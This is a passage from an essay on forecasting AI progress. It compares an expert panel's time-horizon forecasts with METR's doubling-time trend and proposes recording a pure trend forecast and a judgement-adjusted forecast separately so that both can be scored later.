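The panel also forecast time horizons at 80% success, which we can compare with the trend. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. In January, METR had reported a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would give nearly six hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

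The experts' longer forecast is odder because it implies a marked slowdown. They gave an eight-hour horizon even odds of arriving by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months in 2026 to between two and a half and three years afterwards. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Some respondents may have doubted that METR could measure such long horizons, and medians from separate questions needn't be perfectly consistent. But the experts' forecast looks very much like the IEA's solar projections, which started from the latest data and then flattened.

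The panel's forecast of 2050 could still be right, because its definition covers every non-physical occupation, and the time horizon on software tasks could grow for years before AI meets that definition. But the panel's time-horizon answers give some reason to suspect that it expects progress to slow sooner than the evidence suggests.

### Keeping both versions

In 2020, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues set research priorities for AI forecasting using a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see one another's views between rounds. The experts favoured combining several methods. They thought statistical methods were more promising but that other techniques could usefully supplement them. A forecaster who follows that advice can also check whether adding judgement improved the forecast.

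The first step is to write down the trend forecast before considering adjustments. The forecaster chooses the data series, the period for estimating growth, the target date and the prediction interval, and notes whether the headline figure is a median or a date to prepare for. The forecaster does not revise this version later.

The forecaster lists each adjustment to the trend separately, with a reason, a probability and a size. Suppose the trend implies two doublings over the next year. The forecaster knows of a training method that works well in small experiments, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will add two doublings within the year. That raises the average forecast by one doubling, to three. The interval must also widen, because the most likely outcomes are now about two and four doublings. The forecaster doesn't adjust for a vague sense that investors are getting nervous without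 naming an event and a date.

When the result arrives, the forecaster scores both the trend forecast and the adjusted one, in the spirit of Dawid's prequential approach. If growth was 2.8 doublings, the trend missed by 0.8 and the adjusted forecast by 0.2. The forecaster should also check the reason for the adjustment. If the new method failed and something else caused the fast growth, the adjusted forecast was closer by luck.

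Small adjustments are almost impossible to evaluate. Suppose the yearly noise is 0.6 doublings and the adjustments are exactly right on average. A forecaster whose adjustments were 0.3 doublings each, like Cotra's, would need about 125 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the adjustments reduce squared error. With adjustments of one doubling, 11 forecasts would be enough. This is another reason for forecasters to adjust only when information justifies a large change, and to keep records in the same format so that others can combine them.

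Where models still score zero on a task, there is no trend to start from. The forecaster can write down a probability that AI will do the task by a given date, and later compare the accuracy of that forecast with that of a panel's median. Where there is a trend, the forecaster can use past adjustments to judge how much to trust the next one. If past adjustments averaged one doubling but outcomes differed from the trend by only half a doubling in the same direction, the forecaster should halve the next adjustment.
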